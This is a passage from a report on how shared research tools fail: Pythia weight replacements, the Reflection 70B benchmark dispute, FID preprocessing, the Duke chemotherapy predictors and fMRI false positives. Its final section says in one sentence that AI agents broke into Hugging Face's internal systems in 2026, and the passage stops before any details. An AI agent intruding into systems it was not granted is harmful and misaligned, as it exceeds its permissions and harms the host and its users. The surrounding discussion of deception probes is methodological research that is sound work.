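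The strength scale is harder to recover. Goodfire's retired service converted a setting such as 0.6 into some multiple of a feature's direction. The effect of a setting also depends on the direction's length. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports lengths between 0.87 and 2.14 for 40 features in Llama Scope, and a length of 1 for every feature checked in Gemma Scope. At the same setting, the longest direction in that Llama Scope sample would move the activations about 2.5 times as far as the shortest. Researchers steering with Goodfire's weights would need to measure the lengths of the directions before comparing features.

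Goodfire's pirate demonstration could help with the conversion. A researcher could find the pirate feature in the downloaded dictionary, ask the model about the Andromeda Galaxy and increase the multiplier until the answer was entirely in pirate speech. That multiplier should correspond to about 0.5 on Goodfire's scale. It would be only a rough guide if the service scaled each feature differently, but a rerun could test a range of strengths around it and include random features for comparison. No such rerun of the consciousness experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026, though the weights have been public since before the original study.

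## Released models and scoring networks that changed: Pythia, Reflection 70B and FID

A dictionary also depends on the model whose activations it decomposes, and somebody else usually maintains that model. If the owner uploads new weights under the same name, the dictionary still loads, but the activations are no longer the ones it was trained on. In 2023 the nonprofit research group EleutherAI replaced the weights of a family of models in this way.

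### Pythia's new names and new weights

EleutherAI built the Pythia model family largely for interpretability research. It trained two models at each of eight sizes, one on the Pile and one on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate texts. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes two changes that followed an early release.

The first was a change of names on January 20, 2023. The number in a model's name is its parameter count, and there are several ways to count. A language model has one large table that turns tokens into activations and another, the same size in Pythia, that turns activations back into scores for each token. The new names count both tables. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-12b* gives exact totals with both tables and with neither, and the count with one table follows from those:

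| Old name | New name | Neither table | One table | Both tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19M | 70M | 18.9M | 44.7M | 70.4M |
| 350M | 410M | 302M | 354M | 405M |
| 800M | 1B | 806M | 909M | 1,012M |
| 13B | 12B | 11.3B | 11.6B | 11.8B |

The old names did not follow a single rule for counting parameters. The 19M and 800M counts excluded both the embedding and unembedding tables, the 350M count included one of them, and no way of counting gives 13B. EleutherAI didn't reuse any old name for a different size, so a script with an outdated name could not load the wrong size.

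On the same day, EleutherAI made a more important correction. A typo had made one model smaller than intended, according to the EleutherAI changelog reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. EleutherAI replaced that model with one of the right size.

In the second change, on March 31, 2023, EleutherAI overwrote the entire suite with retrained models. In the first release, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models had processed about 4 million tokens per training step and the others about 2 million. The retrained models all use 2 million. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had originally fallen to zero by the end of training for the two largest models but only to 10% of its starting value for the rest. It now falls to 10% for all of them. EleutherAI also adopted a faster way of computing attention and saved extra copies of each model from early in training. It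 reran the paper's experiments on the new models and found no difference in benchmark performance.

The first models are still available under names ending in "v0". The commit history of EleutherAI's *pythia-1b-v0* (2022) starts on November 1, 2022, months before EleutherAI needed a v0 name. This suggests that EleutherAI renamed the original repository and gave its old name to the retrained model. If so, a researcher who had pinned an old commit would probably get an error under the current name, while one who had recorded only the name would get the new weights without warning.

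EleutherAI promised to number later releases so that users could tell them apart, and the current model card states near the top that an earlier version exists. The models are still popular, with about 134,000 downloads of the 12B model in one recent month. Users can still confuse the versions, because the card stored with the first release of the smallest model, *Pythia-70M*, has the same title as the card for its replacement, and the title alone doesn't identify the release.

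### A probe on the wrong release

Biderman and colleagues did not test whether a probe or dictionary trained on one release works on the other. It probably wouldn't, although the file would still load and run because both releases of the 70M model have six layers and 512 activations per token. The equal benchmark scores don't show that it would work, because two models can behave identically while storing the same information in different places.

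A shuffled model shows this most clearly. Suppose somebody reorders the entries of a model's residual stream with a permutation matrix $P$ and makes the matching change to every weight that reads from the stream or writes to it. The activations become

$$x' = P\,x$$

and, apart from rounding, the model's predictions stay exactly the same. But a probe with weights $w$ now computes $w \cdot P\,x$ when it should compute $w \cdot x$. With two activations $x = (3, 0)$, probe weights $w = (1, 0)$ and a threshold of 2, the original model gets a score of 3 and the probe flags the text. In the shuffled model the activations are $(0, 3)$, the score is 0 and the probe flags nothing. No benchmark could tell these two models apart.

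A retrained Pythia model is a different network, not a shuffled copy of the old one. How similar the two are inside depends partly on whether both training runs began from the same random weights. The 70M, 1B and 2.8B models may have changed least, since the faster attention was the only listed change to how they learned. Even in these models, small rounding differences can grow over 143,000 training steps.

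A researcher could find the problem in a dictionary by measuring the loss, as Sam Marks did for GPT-2, because a dictionary trained on different activations should reconstruct the new ones badly. This check doesn't work for a probe, which doesn't reconstruct anything. To find out that a deception probe came from the wrong release, the researcher would have to run it on texts known to be deceptive.

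The overwrite probably affects few instruments today. Lim and colleagues, for example, published their work on Pythia-70M three years after it, so they almost certainly used the retrained model. The main risk is with probes built in the five months before the overwrite, because their makers had no reason to write "v0" in their notes.

### Reflection 70B's faulty upload

Unlike with Pythia, it was unclear which model users of Reflection 70B were supposed to have. On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model." He described it as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that checks its own reasoning for mistakes before answering. Sahil Chaudhary, founder of the data company Glaive AI, had provided the training data and the benchmark scores.

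The first upload of Reflection 70B to Hugging Face had obvious faults. In *70b*, a discussion opened by SabinStargem, users noted a broken tokenizer and wrong sizes for some of the model's internal values. A complete re-upload followed, and then another version in a separate repository.

VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ran Reflection 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, on September 7. It scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer had supposedly improved. Shumer replied the same day that the weights had been affected by a problem during the upload. On September 8 Artificial Analysis reported much better results from a private service that ran the model on the developers' side, though these were still below the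 announced scores. It could not verify which model it had tested, and it asked why the developers had published a different one.

According to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), Shumer's explanation was that the uploaded weights were a mix of several models. This is technically possible because a model this large is split across many files, and files from different training runs would load together without an error, since their weight matrices are the same size. But the replacement weights also did significantly worse in tests than the private service.

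The card for the replacement, Hugging Face's *Reflection Llama-3.1 70B*, describes it as the "new, working version." A user called Enigrand compared it with another of Shumer's uploads on Hugging Face's discussion pages. Judging by their names, one was from the third pass through the training data and the other from the second. But the last of the 15 weight files had the same SHA-256 checksum in both. Another pass of training would normally change that file, so the two uploads were very probably the same model and at least one had a misleading name. Hugging Face displays the checksums, so Enigrand didn't have to download or run either model.

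### Two disputes over where the model came from

Some users believed that Reflection was based on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so it is possible to test this by subtracting each candidate's weights from the new model's and seeing which difference is smaller:

$$\lVert W - W_{\text{Llama 3}}\rVert \quad \text{or} \quad \lVert W - W_{\text{Llama 3.1}}\rVert$$

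leafspark, in *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B-GGUF*, posted a comparison of this kind for ten layers. VentureBeat reported that a third party's comparison pointed to Llama 3, which would also fit the MMLU score from Artificial Analysis. However, this test identifies the parent of the files somebody uploaded. If those files were the wrong ones, it doesn't identify the parent of the model behind the announced scores.

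The other dispute was about whether the private service was passing users' questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Users in *Report*, a discussion opened by gileneo, argued that it was, citing how it divided text into tokens and signs that it was removing the word "Claude" from its answers. Chaudhary denied using Claude or filtering any words, but acknowledged that he could reproduce some of the strange behavior. Outsiders can't settle this from the published weights, because the service may not have been running them. This is a reason to be careful with any interpretability result obtained through a hosted model, including results from Goodfire's Ember.

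### The October scores

Chaudhary published a post-mortem in early October, along with weights, training data and code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists the announced scores and the new ones:

| Benchmark | Announced | Rerun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
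| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |

Chaudhary traced the largest drops to a bug in the scoring code, which mishandled responses from an outside service and inflated the MATH and GSM8K scores. The actual error rate on GSM8K was about six times the announced rate. The drop of two percentage points on HumanEval matters much less, because it is only about three of the test's 164 problems.

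Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, objected that at least four had changed. Both claims are defensible, depending on how large a difference counts as a failure to reproduce.

The scoring bug doesn't explain why the September upload did so badly on MMLU, where the rerun slightly exceeded the announced score. There were at least two separate failures: some of the announced scores were too high, and the uploaded files performed far worse than the model Chaudhary later released. Chaudhary admitted that the developers had launched without checking that people could download and run the model.

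The October release did not end the argument because nobody could show that its weights were the ones used for the September announcement. The commit history of Glaive AI's *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B* (2024) dates the files to September 19, two weeks after the launch, and one skeptic pointed out that the developers could have trained a new model in the meantime. If Chaudhary had recorded the weights' checksums when he first ran the benchmarks, and Shumer had published them in the announcement, anyone could have checked whether the October files were the same, even if every reported score was wrong.

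Shumer later acknowledged that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported." Interconnects' *Artifacts Log 4* argued that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released the same month, largely validated the idea behind Shumer's model. Some evidence suggests that larger laboratories' announced scores are usually close to what outsiders get. Epoch AI's *Self-reported GPQA* compared laboratories' scores on one benchmark with Epoch's own results for seven models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They differed by at most 2.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The comparison covers only one test and one model per laboratory, and those models have since been superseded.

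### The network inside an image score

Judging whether a generated photograph looks real is harder than scoring a benchmark like MMLU, which has an answer key, so image-generation researchers have relied on another neural network to do it. Their most widely used score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), is the closest parallel in machine learning to a shared dictionary, because everyone downloads the same network and few people check how their own copy behaves.

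To compute FID, a researcher takes a set of real images and a set of generated ones and resizes them all to 299 by 299 pixels. Each image then goes through Inception V3, a network that learned to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. The researcher ignores its classifications and keeps its internal activations, a list of numbers for each image. For each set, the researcher calculates the average of these lists, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, give the formula, with hats for the generated images:

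$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu - \hat{\mu}\rVert_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma + \hat{\Sigma} - 2(\Sigma\hat{\Sigma})^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower is better, and two identical sets score zero. If Inception gave only one number per image, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\hat{\sigma}$, the formula would reduce to

$$\text{FID} = (\mu - \hat{\mu})^2 + (\sigma - \hat{\sigma})^2$$

For example, real images with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and generated images with an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, give $0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05$.

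An FID score is meaningful only for the particular network that produced the activations. Researchers using a different software library need a port of Inception, and an error in the port can change the score. In the example, a port that doubled every activation would double the averages and standard deviations and raise the FID from 0.05 to 0.20. The generator would appear four times worse even though it hadn't changed. A port that only shuffled the activations would leave the score unchanged if both sets of images went through it, because FID doesn't depend on the order of the activations. In a dictionary, however, a shuffle invalidates every label.

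### How resizing and compression moved the score

Parmar and colleagues studied the steps before the network, which mattered more than many researchers had assumed. They did not measure the effect of ported weights.

Shrinking an image properly requires blurring it first, so that each new pixel is an average of the old pixels it replaces. The more the image shrinks, the wider the blur has to be. Pillow, a common Python image library, widens the blur automatically, but the standard FID programs for the machine-learning frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch did not. When they shrink an image by a factor of eight, each new pixel replaces a block of 64 old ones but averages only four of them. This turns fine details such as hair into jagged noise, known as aliasing, and changes Inception's activations.

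The researchers first compared a set of face photographs with itself, resizing one copy with Pillow's bicubic method and the other with a different method. They then scored faces from the image generator StyleGAN2 against the real ones, applying the second method to only the generated images in one test and to both sets in another.

| Resizing method | Real faces against themselves | StyleGAN2, generated faces only | StyleGAN2, both sets |
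|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Pillow, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel, no blur | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

All the scores in the first column should be zero. The scores of 4.3 are larger than StyleGAN2's score of 2.98, and recent methods on this dataset typically differed by less than 1. The middle column represents a realistic mistake, because research groups often share precomputed statistics for the real images, and someone who downloads them may resize the generated images with different software.

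Resizing both sets with the same method removes most of the discrepancy, but in the last column the method that discards the most information gets the best score, probably because it hides differences between real and generated faces. The effect was larger for a dataset of faces from artworks, where the score fell from 65.32 with Pillow's bicubic method to 55.09 with no blur.

JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding details that people hardly notice, also affected FID. When Parmar and colleagues saved real faces at Pillow's default JPEG quality and compared them with uncompressed copies, the FID was 21. StyleGAN2's generated faces scored about 3, so by this measure they were much more realistic than the compressed photographs. For a generator trained on JPEG images of churches, compressing its output improved the score from 4.00 to 3.48, so anyone could have reported a better score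 without changing the generator.

The researchers showed that the choice of resizing method could change which training checkpoint of a generator scored best, and which of several competing methods did. To give researchers a common procedure, they released clean-fid, a program that uses Pillow's bicubic resizing and includes precomputed statistics for common datasets. It can't make old scores comparable when the papers don't identify the software and settings they used.

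Inception's weights were intact in all these tests. The differences came from how people prepared its input, and a similar problem affected the GPT-2 dictionaries that failed on longer texts.

### Who disclosed the changes and how long it took

EleutherAI announced its own changes. EleutherAI added a "v0" tag to the first release of the 1B model on March 29, 2023, two days before the overwrite. The other problems came to light in different ways:

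| Problem | Who found it | Time from release to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| One Pythia model too small | EleutherAI | under three months, if it dated from November 2022 |
| Poor scores from Reflection's upload | Artificial Analysis | two days |
| Bug in Reflection's scoring code | Chaudhary, after outsiders' complaints | about four weeks |
| Inconsistent resizing for FID | Parmar and colleagues | about four years |

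The last figure counts from 2017, when Martin Heusel and others introduced FID.

Outsiders caught the Reflection problem quickly, partly because the model had been widely publicized. They could also compare it with the model it was fine-tuned from, since fine-tuning shouldn't make a model much worse. The scoring bug took longer to find because the code was private until October. EleutherAI's example is encouraging, but it depended on the maker noticing the problem and being honest about it. An attacker who replaced a file would not report the change.

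FID's problem lasted longest, even though the programs were public and anyone could have run the test that exposed it. The test compares a set of images with itself, so it requires no generator or new data, and the correct score is zero. But researchers mostly used FID to rank generators, and a score of 7.45 doesn't look wrong to someone who doesn't know what it should be.

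## Earlier failures in computational science: Duke's cancer predictors and fMRI software

Wrong labels and faulty shared tools caused problems in other sciences long before they could affect interpretability research. At Duke University, predictors built partly on mislabeled data helped choose chemotherapy for cancer patients. In brain imaging, thousands of studies used a statistical method that produced far more false positives than researchers intended.

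### How the Duke predictors reached patients

In October 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and others at Duke published a method for predicting which chemotherapy drug would work against a patient's tumor. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, describe it in three steps:

1. From a panel of cancer cells grown in the laboratory, choose the cell lines that are most sensitive to a drug and those that are most resistant.
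2. Compare the activity of thousands of genes in the two groups and select the genes that differ most.
3. Fit a model to those genes that classifies a new sample as sensitive or resistant, and apply it to patients' tumors.

Each predictor is much like a probe, since it learns from labeled examples in one setting and then classifies samples from another. The method was also easy to extend to new drugs, because most of the predictors used a panel of 60 cell lines from the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) whose responses to every chemotherapy drug in use were already public. By August 2009, 212 papers had cited the method.

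Duke started three trials in 2007 and 2008 that used the predictors to choose patients' drugs. The trials enrolled 127 patients, 71 with lung cancer and 56 with breast cancer, according to *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a review by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. The evidence for some of the predictors was weak. The Duke group had tested the cisplatin predictor on ovarian cancer, but its first trial was in lung cancer. The pemetrexed predictor had apparently been tested only once, on 17 lung cancer cell lines. Potti told NCI in March 2008 that it was "probably a little bit premature" to use the pemetrexed predictor to sort patients, but Duke had opened a trial that did so five months earlier.

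Duke's scientific review committee apparently relied on journals' acceptance of the papers. Duke's genomics institute then oversaw the trials, although the university's cancer center had more experience and stricter procedures.

### A gene list shifted by one row

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center, looked into the method because their colleagues wanted to use it. They couldn't reproduce the results from the published description, so they worked backward from the data and figures to find out what the Duke group had done.

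The published gene list for the cisplatin predictor had 45 entries, each for one probe on a gene chip. Baggerly and Coombes checked the activity of the listed genes in the 30 cell lines used to build the predictor and found little difference between the sensitive and resistant lines. When they replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the data table, the two groups separated clearly.

They don't establish how the shift happened, but a header row is enough to cause one. Suppose the software reads a table of measurements without a header and selects rows 2 and 4. A researcher then looks up rows 2 and 4 in a spreadsheet that has column titles at the top:

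| Row number | Table the software reads | Spreadsheet with a header |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gene A | column titles |
| 2 | gene B (selected) | gene A |
| 3 | gene C | gene B |
| 4 | gene D (selected) | gene C |

If the software selected genes B and D, the published list would name A and C, the gene one row above each. In the cisplatin data, the list named the probe in row 97 when the software had used the one in row 98.

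This mistake would not have changed any predictions, because the software still used the right measurements. The shifted labels in the dictionary example did not affect the reconstruction for the same reason. The Duke group argued that nearly all the errors in its posted files were clerical and didn't affect the predictors, which is a reasonable defense of the row shift. But anyone who used the list to learn why the predictor worked would have studied the wrong genes.

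Baggerly and Coombes also had to find out which cell lines the group had used. Each of the 30 could have been in the sensitive group, the resistant group or neither, giving $3^{30}$ (about 206 trillion) combinations. They started from an informed guess, tried all 60 ways of reassigning one cell line, and kept the change that made Duke's software return the most genes from the shifted list. After two rounds, matches had risen from 30 to 41, and the software reproduced the published figure exactly.

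The four entries that still didn't match were for the genes ERCC1 (twice), ERCC4 and FANCM. These were the DNA repair genes that the Duke group had cited as evidence that the predictor made biological sense. Two of the four entries belonged to a different chip, so the study that supplied the data had never measured them, and a row shift can't explain how they got onto the list.

### Reversed labels and repeated samples

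Other errors could have affected the predictions themselves. To test the predictor for doxorubicin, the Duke group used samples from 122 leukemia patients and reported that 23 were sensitive and 99 resistant. The study it cited as the source had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant patients, which suggested that somebody had swapped the labels.

The group later posted its data without row or column names. Baggerly and Coombes matched all 8,958 rows perfectly to NCI's public measurements, which let them identify the cell lines used for training. The supposedly sensitive ones included NCI/ADR-RES, whose name stands for "adriamycin resistant." Adriamycin is a brand name for doxorubicin.

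Reversed labels are more dangerous than a shifted gene list. A predictor that would be right for 80% of patients is right for only 20% if its labels are reversed, and doctors would tend to give the drug to the patients it was least likely to help. Baggerly and Coombes also found reversed labels in the pemetrexed predictor, which was being used to guide treatment at the time. For every drug with more than one source of information, the sources conflicted at least once about which cell lines were sensitive.

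The doxorubicin test data also had repeated samples. Only 84 of the 122 were distinct. One appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times, so no predictor could classify all four copies correctly. In 2008 the group replaced the file with a list of 95 samples, but only 80 of those were distinct, and six appeared with both labels.

The group also combined predictions for single drugs into a prediction for a treatment with four. Baggerly and Coombes found in a spreadsheet that the formula added the four drugs' probabilities of working, then subtracted the product of all four. If each drug has a 50% chance of working, this gives 2 − 0.0625, or about 1.94, which can't be a probability. If the drugs act independently, the chance that at least one works is $1-0.5^4$, or about 94%. All the values from the formula were greater than 1, so the group rescaled them, setting the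 highest to 1 and the lowest to 0. A patient's score therefore depended on which other patients were in the dataset.

When Baggerly and Coombes applied the method without these errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

### Four years of warnings

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 8, 2006 | Baggerly and Coombes send Duke their first questions |
| November 2007 | *Nature Medicine* publishes their letter, with a reply from Potti and Nevins |
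| September 2009 | NCI contacts Duke about the trials |
| October 2009 | Duke suspends all three trials |
| February 2010 | Duke restarts them after an outside review |
| July 2010 | More than 30 statisticians write to NCI's director; Duke suspends the trials again |
| November 2010 | Duke ends two of the trials; the first retraction appears |
| January to March 2011 | Three more retractions appear; Duke ends the third trial |
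| 2012 | A fifth retraction and the Institute of Medicine's report appear |

Duke's leaders at first saw the criticism as a disagreement about obscure statistical methods. Potti and Nevins insisted that their approach was "reproducible and robust" and cited newer papers as evidence that it worked, but those papers also had errors. Two journals declined to publish letters from Baggerly and Coombes about them.

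The review in late 2009 was the best chance to stop the trials for good. While it was under way, Baggerly found that all the validation samples in newly posted Duke data were mislabeled, and he sent the university a report. Duke did not give it to the two outside statisticians conducting the review because it feared biasing them. The statisticians also wrongly believed that no trial was using the pemetrexed predictor. They reported that they could not find enough detail to replicate the published findings, yet concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed." According to the Institute of Medicine, they had relied on data from the researchers they were reviewing.

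NCI then tried to reproduce the cisplatin results itself and failed, even with data and code from the Duke group. It asked for the original raw data. William Barry, a Duke statistician, found the source measurements for one experiment, and they differed from those the group had given NCI. The predictor no longer worked when he used the correct measurements.

Duke found similar problems in other datasets. One came from 133 breast cancer patients at MD Anderson, of whom 34 had responded to treatment and 99 had not. Duke's copy had the same totals because it mislabeled 12 responders as non-responders and 12 non-responders as responders. Comparing the copy with the original row by row exposed the errors, and a checksum of the original table could have shown much earlier that the two differed.

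### Honest mistakes and the misconduct finding

In November 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct. Potti agreed to a settlement without admitting or denying the misconduct.

Despite that finding, some of the errors in the papers may still have been accidental. Row shifts are common, and Baggerly and Coombes had seen them in unrelated work. In one earlier case, somebody deleted a spreadsheet cell and moved the rest of the column up, which mislabeled about a third of a dataset. Even the breast cancer data, with 12 errors in each direction, could in principle be the result of an accident, because reshuffling a correct set of labels always produces equal numbers of both kinds of error. Accidents are a less convincing explanation when the errors repeatedly make a predictor look better, although researchers are also less likely to look for mistakes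 in results they like.

The Institute of Medicine's committee left misconduct to a separate investigation and focused on how to keep faulty tests from reaching patients, whatever caused the faults.

### What the Institute of Medicine required

The Institute of Medicine recommended that a computational test meet these conditions before it guides treatment in a trial:

- The researchers confirm it on samples they did not use to build it, preferably without knowing the patients' outcomes.
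- They put the data, with a description of how they produced it, in a database that somebody else manages.
- They release the computer code and the complete procedure.
- They define the test exactly and lock it, so that nothing changes in later stages.
- A certified clinical laboratory validates the locked test.
- They consult the US Food and Drug Administration, and do not change the test during the trial without amending the protocol.

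Locking a predictor has to include locking its threshold. The Duke group used different thresholds for breast and ovarian tumors without explaining how it chose them. Suppose four patients have scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and all but the first respond to the drug. A threshold of 0.5 classifies three of them correctly. A researcher who has seen the outcomes can pick 0.25 and get all four right, but there is no reason to expect the same success with the next four. The same problem arises when a researcher chooses a cutoff for a deception feature after looking at the transcripts.

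The committee wanted stricter checks for these tests than for tests that measure a single molecule, because doctors usually understand why a single molecule matters. Nobody has comparable intuitions about a combination of 45 genes or a dictionary with 16,384 features, so implausible results are harder to notice.

In their own group, Baggerly and Coombes began keeping row and column names attached to the data throughout an analysis, because many of the errors they had seen came from separating names from data. Feature labels are usually stored separately from the dictionary's weights, so they are open to the same kind of error.

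### Testing brain-scan software on people doing nothing

Duke's errors mostly affected one group's papers. An error in a tool that a whole field uses can spread much further, as happened with software for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow to identify active parts of the brain.

An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each for activity. With so many tests, some will be positive by chance. Analysis software is therefore meant to limit the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the brain, usually to 5%.

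A popular way to do this is to look for clusters of active voxels. The software first keeps the voxels that pass a threshold, such as p = 0.01 or the stricter p = 0.001. It then reports only clusters too large to be likely by chance. To calculate this size cutoff, it has to make assumptions about how noise in neighboring voxels is related.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the three main fMRI software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, on public scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner. They analyzed the scans as if the people had been following an imaginary schedule of tasks, for example ten seconds of activity followed by ten seconds of rest. In one version of the test, they compared two randomly drawn groups. Any significant difference was a false positive, since the groups differed only by chance.

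They did this 1,000 times for each combination of settings, about 3 million analyses in all, and estimated the error rate as

$$\widehat{\text{FWE}} = \frac{\text{analyses with at least one significant result}}{1{,}000}$$

If the software works as intended, about 50 of every 1,000 analyses should have a false positive, though the number should usually vary between 36 and 64 by chance.

Tests of single voxels kept false positives within the 5% limit, but tests of clusters often did not. For one set of scans, with 20 people per analysis and a first threshold of p = 0.01, the cluster tests' false-positive rate was 23% to 31% in AFNI, 13% to 20% in SPM and 14% to 18% in one of FSL's methods (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2017, *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al*). The highest rate in the study was 70%, from FSL on a different set of scans. The stricter first threshold gave much lower rates,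 though they were usually still above 5%.

The main cause was an assumption about noise. SPM and FSL assumed that the correlation between two points falls with distance $d$ along a bell-shaped curve:

$$\rho(d) = e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

*Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), an earlier version of the study, used $\sigma$ = 5 mm for comparison. With that value, the correlation is about 0.14 at 10 mm and 0.0003 at 20 mm. In the real scans, the correlation fell much more slowly with distance. Noise therefore produced large clusters more often than the software's statistical model predicted, and the software wrongly reported them as brain activity.

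A permutation test avoids this assumption. It randomly reassigns people to the two groups many times and records the largest cluster each time, to estimate from the data how large a chance cluster can be. The test kept false positives at about 5% in the comparisons between two groups, but was less reliable for testing whether a single group showed any activity.

### A 15-year-old bug and a number the researchers regretted

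While investigating AFNI's high false-positive rates, the researchers found a bug in 3dClustSim, the AFNI program that calculates how large a cluster must be to count as significant. The bug was 15 years old, and AFNI's developers had fixed it by May 2015, according to a passage quoted in Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*. News coverage focused on the bug, but AFNI's developers replied that its effect was small, and Eklund and colleagues agreed. In their example, fixing it lowered the false-positive rate from 31.0% to 27.1% at the looser threshold and from 11.5% to 8.6% at the stricter one.

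The bug accounted for only about 15% of the large excess over 5% at the looser threshold, but about 45% of the smaller excess at the stricter one.

The developers, Cox, Chen and colleagues, also complained more broadly in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017) that the study's conclusions were "unnecessarily alarmist" because they emphasized the highest false positive rates. Eklund and colleagues conceded that citing the 70% figure had given too pessimistic a picture.

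The researchers also had to correct their estimate of how many studies were affected. The original paper implied that the problem called into question about 40,000 studies, roughly the entire fMRI literature. Nichols expressed regret for that number in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) and made a rough estimate of how many studies had used clusters with a first threshold of p = 0.01 or looser:

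$$40{,}000 \times 0.80 \times 0.59 \times 0.79 \times 0.24 \approx 3{,}600$$

The fractions are the share of papers with original data, the share of those that corrected for multiple tests, the share of those that used clusters, and the share of those with the looser threshold. The journal first declined to publish a correction because it considered the problem a matter of interpretation, but it later agreed. *Cluster failure revisited* (2018) put the share at at least 10% of 23,000 studies. Nichols cautioned that a study with a strong effect could well be right even if it used the faulty method. His estimate also leaves out about 13,000 studies that didn't correct for multiple tests, which is arguably a worse problem.

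FSL defaulted to the looser threshold and SPM to the stricter one. In the sample of 480 studies behind Nichols's estimate, 44 of the 68 that used FSL had a threshold of exactly 0.01, and 206 of the 298 that used SPM had one of exactly 0.001. Many researchers probably kept their software's default. In *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston defended SPM by arguing that the method fails only at a loose threshold, and that experts already knew this. However, the 2018 study found inflated error rates even at the stricter threshold in some tests of a single group.

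### What carries over to interpretability

An interpretability study would repeat Duke's error if it labeled a feature "deception" when the label belonged to the feature in the next row. The equivalent of the fMRI problem would be a flaw in a widely used dictionary, metric or loading function, which would affect every study that relies on it, as happened with FID.

Interpretability researchers could also copy the fMRI study's test. Suppose a researcher wants to search a dictionary for features more active in deceptive transcripts than in honest ones. The researcher could first split a set of honest transcripts into two random halves, run the same search on them, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the search is supposed to have a 5% chance of finding anything by accident, it should find a feature in about 50 of the splits. A much higher number would mean that the method finds "deception" features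 where there is no deception.

The random split is important because critics of the fMRI study objected that resting brains are still active. Eklund and colleagues did find artifacts that were similar across people, apparently from bodily processes such as breathing. These caused false positives when the researchers tested one group for activity, but mattered less when they compared two random groups, because both groups had them.

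Open code and data helped in both cases. Eklund and colleagues could find AFNI's bug only because its code was public. AFNI's developers then used the same scans and the researchers' scripts to check the findings and improve their software. Baggerly and Coombes used public cell-line data to identify samples that the Duke group had posted without names.

In interpretability, a laboratory could release an unsafe model because of a bad feature label, but no patient would receive the wrong drug. The work is also much easier to repeat. The fMRI researchers thought it unlikely that anyone could redo the problematic analyses, because so few groups had archived and shared their data. With an open model and a public dictionary, a researcher can rerun the original prompts without recruiting or scanning anyone.

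Baggerly and Coombes could compare Duke's labels with laboratory measurements of which cells each drug had killed or slowed, but interpretability researchers checking a feature labeled "deception" usually have no independent measurement of what the model was representing.

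## Hugging Face in 2026: an intrusion and files changed after release

The mistakes at Duke and in the fMRI software existed before other researchers began to rely on the results. A sound file can also be compromised later, if someone breaks into the site that stores it or the owner replaces it with something harmful. Most of the dictionaries and open models discussed so far are on one site, Hugging Face. In 2026, AI agents broke into its internal systems, and attackers used its public pages to spread malicious files.

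### Dependence on one host

Google's Gemma Scope, Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B and EleutherAI's Pythia models are all on Hugging Face, and SAELens downloads dictionaries from there by default. A break-in or policy change at this one company could therefore affect much of the field at once. DeLeeuw and colleagues have already lost records because Hugging Face closed its chatbot service.

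On September 2, 2026, the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $11.9 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. As of September, the companies expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved it. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to the community and compatible with other companies' chips. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects that promise to be central to the antitrust reviews.

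Someone repeating a three-year-old measurement needs the old files, and openness doesn't guarantee that they will stay available. Nvidia has also warned that governments could restrict open-source AI and models from China. If that happened, researchers might lose access to Qwen models, and a dictionary for a Qwen model is of little use without the model.

### The July intrusion

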